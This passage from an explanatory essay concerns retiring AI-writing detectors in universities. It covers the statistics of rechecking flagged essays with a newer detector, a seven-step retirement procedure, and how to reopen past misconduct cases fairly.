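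The comparison with the hair cases holds only up to that point. A laboratory can sometimes test a surviving hair for DNA and settle whether it came from the defendant, but there is no such test for an essay. A student's best evidence is a version history, which the student may have deleted after graduating. The FBI also knew which cases its examiners had worked on, whereas a detector's maker does not learn what a school did with a flag, and the school may lose access to the reports when its contract ends. The stakes were higher in the hair cases, where some defendants had been sentenced to death. A university can reasonably limit its review to findings that still affect somebody.

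Rechecking old essays with a newer detector is less conclusive than a DNA test. Suppose a university rechecks the 268 flagged essays from the earlier example, 98 of which students wrote themselves, using a detector with an 85% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If the two tools' errors were independent, the new detector would pass about 97 of the 98 honest essays and about 26 of the 170 AI-written ones. About 79% of the essays that passed would therefore have been wrongly flagged the first time.

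But a detector trained on recent models can miss almost all text from older ones, as Nakajima and Mizuno found with GPT-4. Such a detector would pass nearly all 268 essays, so its result would be almost worthless as evidence. Before using a rerun in a review, the university needs to know how often the new detector identifies text from the models students were using at the time.

A rerun should also count only if it helps the student. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) told staff that Turnitin would check work submitted before 27 August 2025 for newly detectable rewording tools only if they resubmitted it. If a university resubmitted work it had already marked, every honest student would face another chance of being wrongly flagged, when many no longer had their drafts.

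### A retirement procedure

A school, publisher or maker can settle most of this before it starts using or offering a detector:

1. Set a review date a full term before the contract comes up for renewal, and repeat the accuracy test then.
2. Write down the triggers for each response, including a maximum false positive rate, a minimum detection rate and the arrival of a widely used new AI model.
3. Name the person who can suspend the detector at once.
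4. Announce the change to everyone whose work the detector checks, as well as to its users, with the reason, the date and the rule on other detectors.
5. Notify downstream users, meaning anyone who has built the detector into another product or offers copies of it.
6. Archive the version, threshold, test results and every report that contributed to a finding before access ends.
7. Reopen past cases, starting with the most serious penalties.

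Washington State's experience shows why the first step matters. Its renewal date fell mid-semester, so the university had to choose between cutting off instructors' access and paying for a tool it distrusted.

Long notice leaves students subject to a detector their university has already decided to drop. Curtin gave almost four months' notice, during which Turnitin's detector could still flag students' work. It would be fairer to stop accepting flags in new misconduct cases on the day of the announcement and give teachers until the end of term to change their assessments. Mount Royal came close to this in August 2026, when its working group advised staff to avoid detectors in misconduct cases while it went ahead with a recommendation to disable Turnitin's.

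A maker that has published a detector's weights cannot switch off the copies, but it can still reach some of the people using them. It can put the retirement notice at the top of the download page, ask model catalogs and directories to repeat it, and keep the old web address working so that existing links lead to the explanation. A maker that expects to need a recall should host the detector itself or ask users to register for notices. Registration creates a record of which teachers were checking their students, but it would require only an email address and no student text.

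For past cases, the university should write to the students concerned, because someone who accepted a penalty two years ago is unlikely to see a notice about software. It should begin with students who were suspended or expelled, or who still have a finding on their record, and look first for cases with no evidence beyond the flag. If a finding would not meet the university's present standard, it should expunge the record without asking the student to prove who wrote the essay. It should also invite students to report lowered grades and forced rewrites that never reached a misconduct office. Some students who did use AI will also have their records cleared, just as hearing boards at Washington State cleared students whose accusers had presented only a detector score.
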